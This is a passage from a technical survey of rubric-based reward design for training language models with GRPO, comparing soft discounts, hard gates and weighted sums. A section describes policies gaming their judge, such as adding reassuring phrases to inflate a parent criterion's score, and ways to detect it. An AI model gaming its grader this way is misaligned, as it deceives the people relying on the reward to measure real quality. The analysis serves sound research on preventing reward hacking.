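Suppose all eight responses in a group score 0 on A, three of them meet B, and they are otherwise identical. B is worth 3 of the 10 points, so the three responses are ahead by $0.3\lambda$. Write $d$ for this gap. The group mean lies $3d/8$ above the lower reward, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,d/8$. The advantage of a response that meets B is

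$$\frac{d - 3d/8}{\sqrt{15}\,d/8} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{15}} = 1.29$$

The gap $d$ cancels, and the retention factor cancels with it.

| Retention factor | Reward gap | Advantage with B | Advantage without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0.30 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some training code adds a small constant to the standard deviation, but this has little effect. With the constant of 0.0001 that Fan and colleagues use, the advantages shrink by 0.3% when the factor is 0.2 and by 6% when it is 0.01.

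The incentive disappears only if the factor is exactly zero and the score on A is also zero. If the judge gives all eight responses 0.02 on A, B keeps 2% of its credit and the advantages return to +1.29 and −0.77. This affects GEAR's activation conditions because they multiply the child's score by the parent's, even though their retention factor is 0.

The discount works again if even one response in the group meets the parent. Suppose one response meets A and B, three meet only B, and four meet neither. The three that meet only B have an advantage of +0.43 under the weighted sum and −0.22 with a retention factor of 0.2. The discount therefore works on prompts where the policy sometimes meets A, but not where it almost never does. At a pass rate of 5% on A, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no response that meets it.

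The same cancellation makes a small weight on an auxiliary reward unsafe on hard prompts, as Li and colleagues found. The two cases are closely related, because the credit for B can be split into two parts:

$$w_B\, s_B\,\big(\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,q_A\big) = \lambda\, w_B\, s_B + (1-\lambda)\, w_B\, s_B\, q_A$$

The second part depends on A, as under a gate. The first part rewards B whether or not A is met, with the small weight $\lambda w_B$, which is 0.6 points in the potassium rubric, or 15% of A's weight. In Li and colleagues' calculations, when attempts at the primary goal succeeded 20% of the time or less, no auxiliary weight was safe, down to a thousandth of the primary weight. If the policy initially favoured the auxiliary behaviour, this was already true at a 45% success rate. They assumed that no response can earn both rewards, but a response can satisfy both A and B, so the limits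 for a rubric are probably less strict.

If a true conclusion has some value without the explanation, a response with only B is better than one with neither, and the push towards B is in the right direction. But the push is too strong. GEAR gives B a fifth of its weight here, while the policy gets an update as strong as if B had its full weight.

This affects yes-or-no rewards much less. In a mixed group of eight, their standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes little from group to group. With partial credit, the standard deviation has no such lower limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models on the share of people who had named an item. If only one response in a group hit an item, it got the same advantage whether one person out of 40 had named that item or all 40 had. One model's training diverged after about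 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the method controlled response length, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

### Ways to restore the discount

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which drops groups whose rewards are all equal. DAPO's rule doesn't help here because the rewards in a discounted group still differ slightly.

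Leaving out the division restores the discount. In the group where everyone fails A, the advantage of a response with B falls from 0.19 under the weighted sum to 0.04 with a retention factor of 0.2. Training still encourages B without A, but only about a fifth as strongly.

In Li and colleagues' model, training without the division ends with whichever behaviour earns more on average. The careful policy earns 7 points when it satisfies both A and B and nothing otherwise, while the shortcut always earns B's leftover 0.6 points. The careful policy therefore wins if it succeeds more than 8.6% of the time, compared with 43% under the weighted sum. The retention factor thus matters again, though training on very hard prompts still ends with the shortcut.

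Without the division, prompts with closely spaced rewards have little influence on training. But the division also magnifies noise, which is why Li, Zhang and colleagues left it out of DARLING, and a discount makes this problem worse. Suppose three of the eight responses in a group meet B, and noise alone scatters the judge's scores for A around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. This noise makes up about 2% of the variance in the rewards under the weighted sum, but about 28% with a retention factor of 0.2. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the minimum error of a normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

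A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of rewards across a whole batch of prompts. All groups then share one divisor, so a gap of 0.06 stays a fifth of a gap of 0.30. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, training on the fractional reward kept improving with this scaling. But scaling by group gave better results with a 2B model, so the best choice may depend on the model.

Neither change can fix a rule that gives too much credit. Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B equally for correct programs and for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Without the division, pass@4 fell from 0.459 before training to 0.391. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593, and Trust-Anchored Gating did equally well.

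Another option is to skip every group in which all responses fail the parent. That removes the push towards B, but it also discards the group's training signal on every other criterion. A HealthBench rubric has almost 11 links on average, so skipping a group whenever all its responses fail any one parent might leave few groups.

Gating only the groups where no response reaches the threshold on A wastes less. In those groups, the training code sets B's credit to zero for all eight responses and leaves the other criteria alone. In all other groups, it uses the ordinary discount. GRPO only compares responses within a group, so different groups can safely follow different rules. The rule is most vulnerable to judge errors, because one false pass on A switches the whole group back to the discount and gives that response the largest advantage. The gate also withholds whatever credit B deserves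 on its own. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on a rubric.

Normalising each criterion separately, as *GDPO* does with its rewards, would make this problem worse. If all eight responses fail A equally, B's discounted scores are again normalised to +1.29 and −0.77, even when the responses differ on many other criteria. Under plain GRPO, those other differences add to the standard deviation and keep B's share of the advantage small.

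Developers could normalise first and then apply the discount, so that B contributes only +0.26 and −0.15 in this group. But this creates a new loophole, because a response without B has a negative score on B, and failing A would shrink that negative score too.

### When the judge's scores are not probabilities

GEAR's formula needs parent scores between 0 and 1, but some judges use a different range. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores a criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", which runs from −1 to 1. This works well in a weighted sum, where it reduces ties. In GEAR, however, a parent score of −0.8 and a retention factor of 0.2 would give a multiplier of −0.44, so meeting the child criterion would lower the total score. A developer has to rescale such scores first, for instance by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

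A score in the right range can still be a poor measure of whether the response meets the parent criterion. Suppose the judge is unsure about the parent, A, and gives 0.6 when a response meets it and 0.4 when it doesn't. With a retention factor of 0.2, B then keeps 68% of its score in the first case, when it should keep all of it, and 52% in the second, when it should keep only 20%.

Fan and colleagues studied such differences between criteria for weighted sums. They split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts:

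- a base signal, which depends only on how many more criteria the better response meets
- an imbalance term, which is positive if the judge is more decisive about the criteria that only the better response meets
- the remaining noise in the scores

The imbalance can widen the correct gap or reverse it. The table shows how often the raw scores ranked a pair correctly in each case. Each RubricHub-6 prompt has 16 criteria and six responses, labelled by a model.

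| Judge | Dataset | Imbalance helps | Imbalance hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

Rescaling the criteria to remove this imbalance amplifies the noise. If the average scores for met and unmet responses differ by 0.2, rescaling multiplies the noise by five, compared with 1.25 for a difference of 0.8. Rescaling did the most harm with the stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B. On RubricHub-6, the share of groups this judge ranked entirely in the right order fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

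Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores instead. For each group of responses, their method pools and sorts the scores on all criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores are as close as possible to their cluster's median. It raises scores below the lower median to that median, lowers scores above the upper median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. No criterion can then contribute more than the distance between the two medians, before weighting.

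On RubricHub-6 with Qwen3.6-27B, this clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 37.0% to 42.1%. The other gains were between 0.5 and 1.9 points. Clipping also helped in training. Mistral-7B's WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 after training on raw scores, to 48.5 with probabilities and to 52.2 with clipped scores, averaged over three runs.

Using the clipped scores for a parent would be risky. A discount should depend on whether the response meets A, but clipping only places a score relative to others in the group. If nearly all scores in a group are negative, the upper median can be negative too. A log-probability difference of −3 means a probability of about 5%, but if it were the upper median, rescaling the interval to run from 0 to 1 would turn it into 1. The children would then receive full credit even though the parent failed. A safer combination would use probabilities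 for the discount and clipped scores for the sum. Fan and colleagues tested clipping only on criteria without dependencies.

### Raising the judge's confidence in the parent

Under a soft discount, a policy can gain by misleading the judge into any added confidence in the parent, even without a false pass. Suppose the potassium reply adds "your blood results look reassuring", which still doesn't say that 3.9 is normal, and the judge's score for A rises from 0.2 to 0.45. A's contribution grows by 0.10, and the discount on B shrinks, which adds another 0.054. With a child gate at 0.5, the reply would gain only the 0.10, and if the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, it would gain nothing.

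Small gains like these are easier for a policy to find than a complete bluff. If one of eight otherwise identical replies has the reassuring phrase, that reply gets an advantage of +2.65, and the next round can build on it. The same gradual increase in reward also encourages honest progress towards A, so removing it would remove that incentive too.

How easily a policy can raise its reward in small steps depends on the judge. In Fan and colleagues' data, 94% of Mistral-7B's probabilities on PointRubric were above 0.98 or below 0.02, which leaves little room for gradual increases. For Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6, the figure was 57%. Intermediate probabilities make the discount better informed but also give the policy more to exploit.

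No study seems to have observed a policy doing this to a parent criterion under a soft discount. The closest evidence comes from policies that exploited judges' biases under other rewards, as in the CHERRL runs. Wang and colleagues include among these biases a preference for responses that contain favorable statements about themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the policy in He and colleagues' early experiments misled its judge with such statements. A policy could use them to raise a parent's score too.

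The automatic leak measurement by Lv and colleagues would miss this leak, because it relies on the training judge to decide whether the parent has failed. Once a bluff raises A's score above 0.5, the measurement counts B's credit as earned.

Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades the policy's responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. Developers could adapt this check for a soft discount by comparing the two judges' average scores on parent criteria alone. A widening gap would suggest that the policy is learning to sound as if it met those criteria, while a constant gap would only mean that one judge is stricter.

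### How credit changes along a chain

Doubt accumulates when criteria form a chain. Suppose each criterion is a strong prerequisite of the next and the judge scores every one at $s = 0.9$. GEAR calculates each adjusted score from the one before:

$$q_{n+1} = s\,\big(\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,q_n\big)$$

The table shows a chain of four criteria below A, with a retention factor of 0.2. In the last column, the response fails A completely but scores 0.9 on each criterion below it.

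| Criterion | Judge's score | Adjusted, A at 0.9 | Adjusted, A at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First below A | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Soft discounting takes away about a fifth of a good response's credit for the fourth criterion, even though the judge scores all four criteria at 0.9. A hard gate at 0.5 would leave those scores unchanged. GRPO would cancel a discount that shrank all rewards in a group equally, but this one shrinks the scores for later criteria in a chain more than those for earlier ones. Final conclusions therefore count for less than their weights suggest, compared with an easy criterion that has no parent.

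Discounting the last criterion is justified if a score of 0.9 means each criterion has a 10% chance of having failed, independently of the others, because all five then hold only 59% of the time. But if the judge gives 0.9 to criteria that are clearly met, the response loses credit it should have received.

The last column shows the opposite error. A's failure matters less with every link because GEAR treats the partly discounted parent as partly met. Both columns approach 0.64, so at the end of a long chain, whether the response had met A would hardly affect the score. With a retention factor of 0, every score in the last column would stay at zero.

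Linking A directly to every later criterion would stop this recovery. Credit for the second criterion would fall from 0.31 to 0.06 when A fails. But it would also fall from 0.78 to 0.71 in the good response, because the discount for the judge's slight uncertainty about A would apply twice.

These losses are large in practice. When the judge scored both parent and child at 0.5 or higher, GEAR kept an average of 27% of the child's score. A strong prerequisite that scores 0.5 would by itself leave 60%, and an activation condition with the same score would leave 50%. The rest of the loss must come from the child's other parents and from criteria further up the graph. GEAR kept 65% in the pairs that people had labelled as satisfied.

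## Hard and soft rules tested side by side, and the cases each suits

Lv and colleagues compared the rules most directly, training the same policies on the same rubrics with a weighted sum, a hard gate and GEAR's soft discount. The soft discount did much better than the other two, and the hard gate did worse than the weighted sum, which ignores the dependencies. With Trust-Anchored Gating, by contrast, a hard gate prevented a collapse that ungated rules caused. The two results are compatible, mainly because the parent criterion was much harder to check in one case than in the other.

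### One pipeline, three rules

Lv and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with rubrics for medicine, writing and law. During training, Qwen3-8B judged whether responses met the criteria, and the hard gate used the same dependency graph as the soft discount. After 350 steps of GRPO, a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the policies on new prompts (500 medical, 100 writing and 50 legal). Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

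| Policy | Rule | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Soft discount | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weighted sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard gate | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Soft discount | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

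The soft discount beat the weighted sum in all six comparisons, by 5.5 to 8.4 points. The hard gate scored below the sum in all six, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.4 to 0.9 points, so only the smallest of these differences is in much doubt. But that deviation doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of 50 legal questions. A single run with a larger policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave the same order, with the discount scoring 75.8, the sum 69.1 and the gate 66.7.

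Lv and colleagues also added the discount to three existing training methods: the explicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues; MeRF, which describes the reward to the policy in its prompt; and RuscaRL, which uses the rubric to guide the policy while it writes its training answers. The discount raised each method's average by roughly 5.5 to 6.5 points. But with Qwen2.5-7B, the methods' averages without the discount ranged from 52.6 to 68.6, so the choice of method mattered more than the combining rule.

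### Which part of the discount helps

Lv and colleagues changed one part of the discount at a time to see where the gain came from. The table lists the Qwen2.5-7B results from worst to best. The exponent is GEAR's strength parameter γ.

| Reward | Average score | Leakage per linked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 0 |
| Discount with random links | 65.6 | not reported |
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 0.0922 |
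| Discount, exponent 4 | 68.0 | 0.0005 |
| Conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | not reported |
| Discount, same factor for all links | 70.0 | not reported |
| Discount, exponent 0.5 | 70.7 | 0.0158 |
| Discount, exponent 2 | 71.6 | 0.0011 |
| Discount, default (exponent 1) | 72.6 | 0.0032 |

The random links had the same number and types as the real ones but connected the wrong criteria. They gave slightly worse results than the weighted sum, so shrinking some scores at random doesn't help. Soft discounting with the random links still did better than hard gating with the real ones. With the real links and one shared retention factor, the average rose to 70.0. Using separate factors for weak prerequisites, strong prerequisites and activation conditions added another 2.6 points.

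The run with exponent 4 suggests why the hard gate did so badly. At that setting, a child keeps only 0.2% of its score when a strong prerequisite fails and 13% when a weak one fails, so the main difference from the hard gate is that a parent score of 0.4 still counts as 0.4 instead of as a failure. This version scored 68.0, four points more than the gate, and the default discount scored 4.6 points more than that. Roughly half of the gap between the discount and the gate therefore seems to come from using graded parent scores, and half from leaving some credit when the parent fails.

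The sweep is less informative about weak discounts. An activation condition has a retention factor of 0, which stays 0 when raised to any positive power. Raising the exponent from 0 to 0.5 therefore applies activation conditions in full but discounts prerequisites only mildly. That first step produced 4.3 of the 6.2 points gained and removed 83% of the leakage. Activation conditions may account for much of this, but Lv and colleagues report no run that used them alone.

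### Writing the condition into the criterion

Developers can also keep the weighted sum and write the condition into the child criterion. In the potassium example, B could become "concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause because the level is normal". Lv and colleagues did this for every link in their graph. This raised the average to 69.9 with Qwen2.5-7B and to 70.4 with Llama-3.1-8B, a little over half of the gain from the discount.

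Rewritten criteria and the hard gate make a child criterion's credit depend on the same conditions, but the rewritten criteria scored about six points higher, so requiring the conditions can't be why the gate does worse. The gate combines separate verdicts, and one wrong "no" on any criterion above the child removes all of the child's credit. With a rewritten criterion, the judge considers the condition and the child together and can give an intermediate score.

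It is safer to require the response to meet a condition than to introduce the condition with "if". A response that never mentions the potassium level satisfies "if the response says that the level is normal, it concludes that low potassium is unlikely" if the judge reads the criterion literally. *MetaRubric* uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for high scores that judges give when the information or action a criterion requires is missing, and its results support explicit checks for required content. Even when the condition is a requirement, the judge may check only half of the criterion, a mistake that accounted for about a third of the false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

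Rewriting suits a rubric with a few links and a judge that handles two-part criteria well. It needs no change to the training code, but developers can no longer tell from the verdict whether the response failed the condition or the child criterion.

### What the final scores measure

Lv and colleagues scored the trained policies with the benchmarks' own rubrics, the same kind of rubric the policies had trained on. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted-sum policy also improved on HealthBench's own criteria, but its answers became much less appropriate. Lv and colleagues don't report a measure like appropriateness, so the six-point gain could have come with a similar decline.

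They checked whether the result depends on the judge. With each benchmark's own evaluation procedure, including GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench, the discount still led the weighted sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points, and the hard gate trailed it by 1.6 to 2.6. When they replaced the graph builder, the training judge and the final judge with models from outside the Qwen family, the discount still led the sum by 5.9 points. They don't report a result for the hard gate in that test.

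In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, annotators also preferred those from the policy trained with the discount to those from the policy trained with the weighted sum, choosing them in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. The 95% confidence interval, 66.7% to 78.3%, corresponds to about 225 such pairs. The comparison didn't include the hard gate, and annotators judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether a doctor or lawyer would consider them correct.

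HealthBench's score is itself a weighted sum, yet training with the discount scored higher on it than training with a weighted sum. One possible reason is that a discount makes parent criteria more valuable. If B scores 0.9 in the potassium example, raising A from 0 to 1 adds 4 points under the weighted sum and 6.2 under the discount. This strengthens the incentive to get the basics right first, after which the criteria that depend on them count almost in full. But a hard gate would add even more, 6.7 points, and it still performed worse than the discount. A stronger incentive to meet the parent criterion apparently helps little if the judge often scores that criterion wrongly.

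### Diagnostics that are hard to reconcile

Lv and colleagues measured both leakage and how much deserved credit each rule keeps. To measure the credit kept, they took every linked pair in which the judge scored both criteria at 0.5 or higher, and divided the child's adjusted score by its original score. They repeated both tests on the 300 hand-labelled pairs.

| Measure | Weighted sum | Soft discount | Hard gate |
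|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, judge's labels | 0.0922 | 0.0032 | 0 |
| Leakage, human labels | 0.082 | 0.010 | not reported |
| Earned credit kept, judge's labels | 100% | 27% | 19% |
| Earned credit kept, human labels | 100% | 65% | 23% |

The discount removes 96.5% of the leakage when measured with the judge's labels, and 88% when measured with the human labels.

Under GEAR's formula, a child keeps at least half of its score, whatever the type of link, if its only parent scores at least 0.5 and has no parents itself. The average can be as low as 27% only if at most 54% of the pairs are this simple. That proportion of simple pairs would be possible only if each of them kept exactly 50% and all the other pairs kept nothing.

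The hard gate implies a stricter limit. If it passes parents that score 0.5 or higher, the child in a simple pair keeps its whole score, so an average of 19% means at most 19% of the pairs are simple. Yet 70% of dependent criteria have only one parent. With an average of 1.37 parents per dependent criterion, those single-parent criteria account for about half of all links.

Failures further up the graph could explain part of the difference, because a parent that scores well can still get a low adjusted score if its own parent failed. But even if a strong prerequisite scores 0.5 and depends strongly on a criterion that fails completely, its adjusted score is 0.1 and the child keeps 28% of its score, slightly more than the reported average. For the average to fall to 27%, most pairs would need several failures above them.

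The leakage results make this explanation less likely. The discount removed so much of the leaked credit that many of the children must have depended on activation conditions or on several parents. But under GEAR's construction rules, an activation condition never has a parent of its own, so a child that depends only on an activation condition forms a simple pair with it. Such a child keeps at least half of its score under the discount and all of it under the gate once the condition is met. If these pairs were common in both tests, the discount and the gate should have kept far more earned credit.

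The discount kept more than twice as much credit in the human test as in the automatic test, while the hard gate's figure hardly changed. The discount's increase is unexpected. In the automatic test, the judge had scored every parent at 0.5 or higher, but in the human test it could have given a low score to a parent that people considered met, which would reduce the credit kept. A sample with many weak prerequisites could explain the result, since a failed weak prerequisite leaves at least 60% of the credit under the discount and none under the gate.

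Lv and colleagues don't explain the differences or say how many links of each type the graphs contain or how the types are distributed in either test. For HealthBench, the hard gate uses the judge's yes-or-no verdict, but the diagnostic uses its probability. If the judge often answered "no" while giving a probability above 0.5, the gate would remove credit that the diagnostic counts as earned. Each human label also covers only one pair, so some of the removed credit may have depended on another parent that really had failed.

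The benchmark scores come from separate evaluations and don't depend on these diagnostics. But a developer can't use the diagnostics to predict how much credit a discount would leak or keep on another rubric, so it is better to measure both on that rubric, separately for each type of link.

### Why the hard gate loses here and wins elsewhere

Li and colleagues tested Trust-Anchored Gating under very different conditions.

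| | Comparison by Lv and colleagues | Trust-Anchored Gating |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the parent | A small language model | A known answer or program tests |
| Links | About 11 per medical rubric | One parent, one or two children |
| Child | Often another substantive requirement | An easy extra, such as brevity |
| Final score | The whole rubric | The parent alone |
| Hard gate against equal or written weights | Lower in all six comparisons | Far higher for brevity |

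The choice between a hard and a soft rule probably depends most on how reliably the parent criteria are checked. Suppose a child has three parents, the response meets all of them, and the judge wrongly fails each one independently 20% of the time. Under a hard gate, the child keeps its credit only 51% of the time. With a single parent, checked by a program that makes this mistake 1% of the time, the child keeps its credit 99% of the time.

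A soft discount helps with a noisy judge, and it helps more when the prerequisites are weak. With yes-or-no verdicts and the same 20% error rate, a child with three strong prerequisites keeps 59% of its credit on average under the discount, only slightly more than under the gate. With three weak prerequisites, it keeps 78%. Graded scores help further if the judge tends to give intermediate scores when it is wrong, because a parent wrongly scored at 0.4 still counts as partly met.

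The child criteria also differ. Brevity is far easier to achieve than correctness, but the child in a medical rubric is often a further conclusion or detail, which may be as hard to get right as the parent and useful to the reader by itself. Withholding all credit for such a child when the parent fails therefore does less to protect the parent and discards more credit for useful content.

The final score also favours the gate in Li and colleagues' test but not in Lv and colleagues'. Li and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, which is the parent criterion. The benchmarks used by Lv and colleagues also award points for the child criteria, so a model trained with a rule that gives them little weight would score worse there even if it did well on the parent.

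Other experiments fit this explanation. In *H²R*, software checks a mathematical answer, and a correct one earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the reasoning. The hard gate gave the best accuracy, though by perhaps two problems. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers got high scores for their reasoning. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trains a model to write programs that solve optimisation problems, and a simulator counts how many constraints each solution violates. The original reward gives no credit for quality if a solution violates any constraint. A softer version deducted 0.15 per violation, so a solution with a quality of 0.9 and two violations got 0.6. The softer version lowered the pass rate, averaged over three runs, to 57.4%.

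*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found the opposite, that multiplication worked better than a gate, but its parent reward was continuous. This again suggests that the choice depends on the quality of the parent's check, because a simulator can identify a violation exactly, while a continuous reward for a good answer has no natural passing threshold.

This explanation of the conflicting results is still untested. Lv and colleagues didn't compare the hard gate across judges of different accuracy, and Li and colleagues didn't test GEAR's discount with a checkable parent. An experiment that varied only the judge's error rate on the parent would show the error rate at which the better rule changes.

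### Measuring how reliable the parent's check is

*RAR²* (2026) tests for criteria that a judge can't score consistently. For each criterion, it splits the variation in average verdicts into stable differences between responses and inconsistency in the judge. It keeps the criterion if stable differences are at least 55% likely to account for half or more of the variation. Otherwise it drops the criterion and rescales the remaining weights.

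This estimate allows for its own uncertainty. A simpler version, which used a single best estimate with the same boundary of one half, did worse than the full method on every test set, by 0.20 to 1.06 percentage points.

An unreliable parent criterion should not be dropped from the rubric, because its children would then earn full credit whether or not the response met the parent. A developer could instead keep all the parents, applying a hard gate to those the judge scores consistently and a soft discount to the others. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, for example if it always mistakes a confident tone for a correct reading. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with human labels would reveal such errors.

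Graded scores aren't always better than yes-or-no verdicts. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models on questions about images, argues that current judges can't give consistent fine-grained scores and that a plain yes or no reduces noise. It multiplies the rewards for deciding whether to reason, for the reasoning and for the answer. Training with this product gave a score 3.3 points higher than training with a sum on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics. Together, *SAIL-RL* and the results of Lv and colleagues suggest trying both kinds of score with the intended judge instead of assuming that a probability is more informative.

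### Mixed designs

Developers can combine hard and soft rules in one rubric. The simplest mixture gives partial credit for ordinary criteria and reserves a veto for a few serious faults, as in *CARE* and the method of Tian and colleagues. The ablation in *CARE* is the better evidence for this design because it isolates the effect of the veto.

*HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, gives a score of 0 to any response that fails a safety-critical criterion. Models often meet 10 of 11 criteria on a task and still score 0 because the one they fail is safety-critical. Many of these safety criteria concern whether the model placed an order, such as for a test or treatment, which a program can check in the environment's audit log. The environment also assigns weights to six aspects of quality, including 0.20 for safety, but uses them only for diagnosing model performance.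 Adding the weighted scores to the reward would let good documentation make up for a dangerous omission.

A veto can also cover just part of the reward. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, groups criteria into dimensions and scores each dimension from −1 to 1. If an agent violates a strict criterion, that dimension gets a penalty score, while the others keep theirs. With three equally weighted dimensions, a penalty of −1 in one and full scores in the other two give a total of 0.33 rather than 0. This preserves more reward differences for GRPO to use, but good work elsewhere can partly offset the violation. *RUBAS* uses programs for every check except recognising refusals, which uses a judge.

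*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a soft veto, a gate that combines several minimum requirements and sharply reduces the reward when the score on any of them is close to zero. A small smoothing constant limits how strongly the gate reacts to changes near zero. This gate suits requirements that a judge grades on a scale, but a response that fails one severely can still earn a little reward, which may be unacceptable for a safety rule.

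A gate can still cause problems if the training algorithm normalises each reward separately. *CONCUR* (2026) trained one model on several tasks using five reward pairs, each with a primary reward and an auxiliary reward that depended on it. It found that the gated auxiliary reward could conflict with the ranking set by the primary one. Neither keeping the auxiliary rewards nor dropping them worked well. With ordinary GRPO, developers can avoid this problem by combining the scores first and normalising only the total.

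### Choosing a rule

The table sorts the cases by how reliably one can check the parent, how often the policy meets it, how much the child is worth without the parent, how much harm a failure does, and whether the prompt determines if the condition holds. "Experiment" means a training comparison supports the choice in at least one setting. "Argument" means the choice follows from the formulas or related results.

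| Case | Suitable rule | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the parent, and the child is easy to earn | Hard gate on the child | Errors are rare, and an ungated child distracts from the parent | Experiment (Li and colleagues) |
| A small judge checks many linked criteria | Soft discount | A wrong "no" removes only part of the credit | Experiment (Lv and colleagues) |
| The child is useful without the parent | Soft discount with a high retention factor | A gate would discard real value | Experiment for different factors by link type, argument for any particular value |
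| The parts are useless separately | Complete group, possibly with graded credit | No part should earn points alone | Experiment in medicine (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) |
| The policy almost never meets the parent | Graded credit for the parent, little or none for the child | A veto gives no signal, and leftover credit trains the child alone | Argument |
| The policy almost always meets the parent | Weighted sum | The rules give nearly the same rewards | Argument |
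| Failure does serious harm, and the check is reliable | Veto | Other merits should not offset the harm | Experiment for exploits (*CARE*), argument for safety |
| Failure does serious harm, but the check is unreliable | Large penalty during training, with human review before release | A veto would magnify the judge's errors | Argument |
| The prompt settles the condition | Include or remove the criterion before training | The response cannot escape the condition | Argument |
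| The response controls the condition for a penalty | Put the condition into the wording of the fault, and reward the wanted behaviour separately | Avoiding the condition then earns nothing extra | Experiment for rewriting in general, argument for this use |
| A few grave faults among many ordinary criteria | Partial credit with a veto on the faults | Most differences between responses remain visible | Experiment (*CARE*) |
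| A checkable first hurdle, then judged criteria | Hard gate on the hurdle, soft discount below it | Each rule applies where its check suits it | Argument |

When the prompt alone determines whether a condition holds, a model can decide this in advance. *PReMISE* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model, without showing it any response, whether a response to the user's request could clearly succeed or fail on a given criterion. A developer could run the same check once per criterion before training and leave out the criteria that don't apply. For a serious condition such as pregnancy, it would be worth having a person check the decisions, since a wrong one would remove a penalty from every response to that prompt.

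Most of the other information is also available before training. A developer can sample several responses per prompt from the untrained policy, have people label the parent criteria in some of them, and compare these labels with the judge's verdicts. This gives the policy's pass rate and both of the judge's error rates. To estimate what the child is worth when the parent fails, people can compare responses that meet neither criterion with responses that meet only the child. If they hardly prefer the responses that meet the child, the retention factor should be close to zero.

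Some parents fit more than one row, and the harm then matters most. Suppose a model must recommend urgent care for a dangerous symptom, but it rarely does so and the judge often misreads its advice. Applying a veto from the start would leave many groups with no training signal and let the judge's false passes dominate the reward in others. *What Broke & Why* warns that too strict a gate on a very hard task keeps the policy from starting to learn. Before applying the veto, the developer could improve the check, for example by requiring the recommendation in a fixed format that a program can read, and raise the pass rate by training on easier cases.

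The right row can change as the policy learns. The policy may meet a parent criterion in 2% of responses at the start and 60% later, so a developer could begin with graded credit and tighten the rule over time, which in GEAR would mean raising the exponent. Lv and colleagues kept the exponent fixed within each run, so their results don't show whether a schedule would work better than the default. A stricter rule also increases the reward the policy can gain by misleading the judge, so the developer would have to measure the judge's errors again on the policy's current responses before each change.
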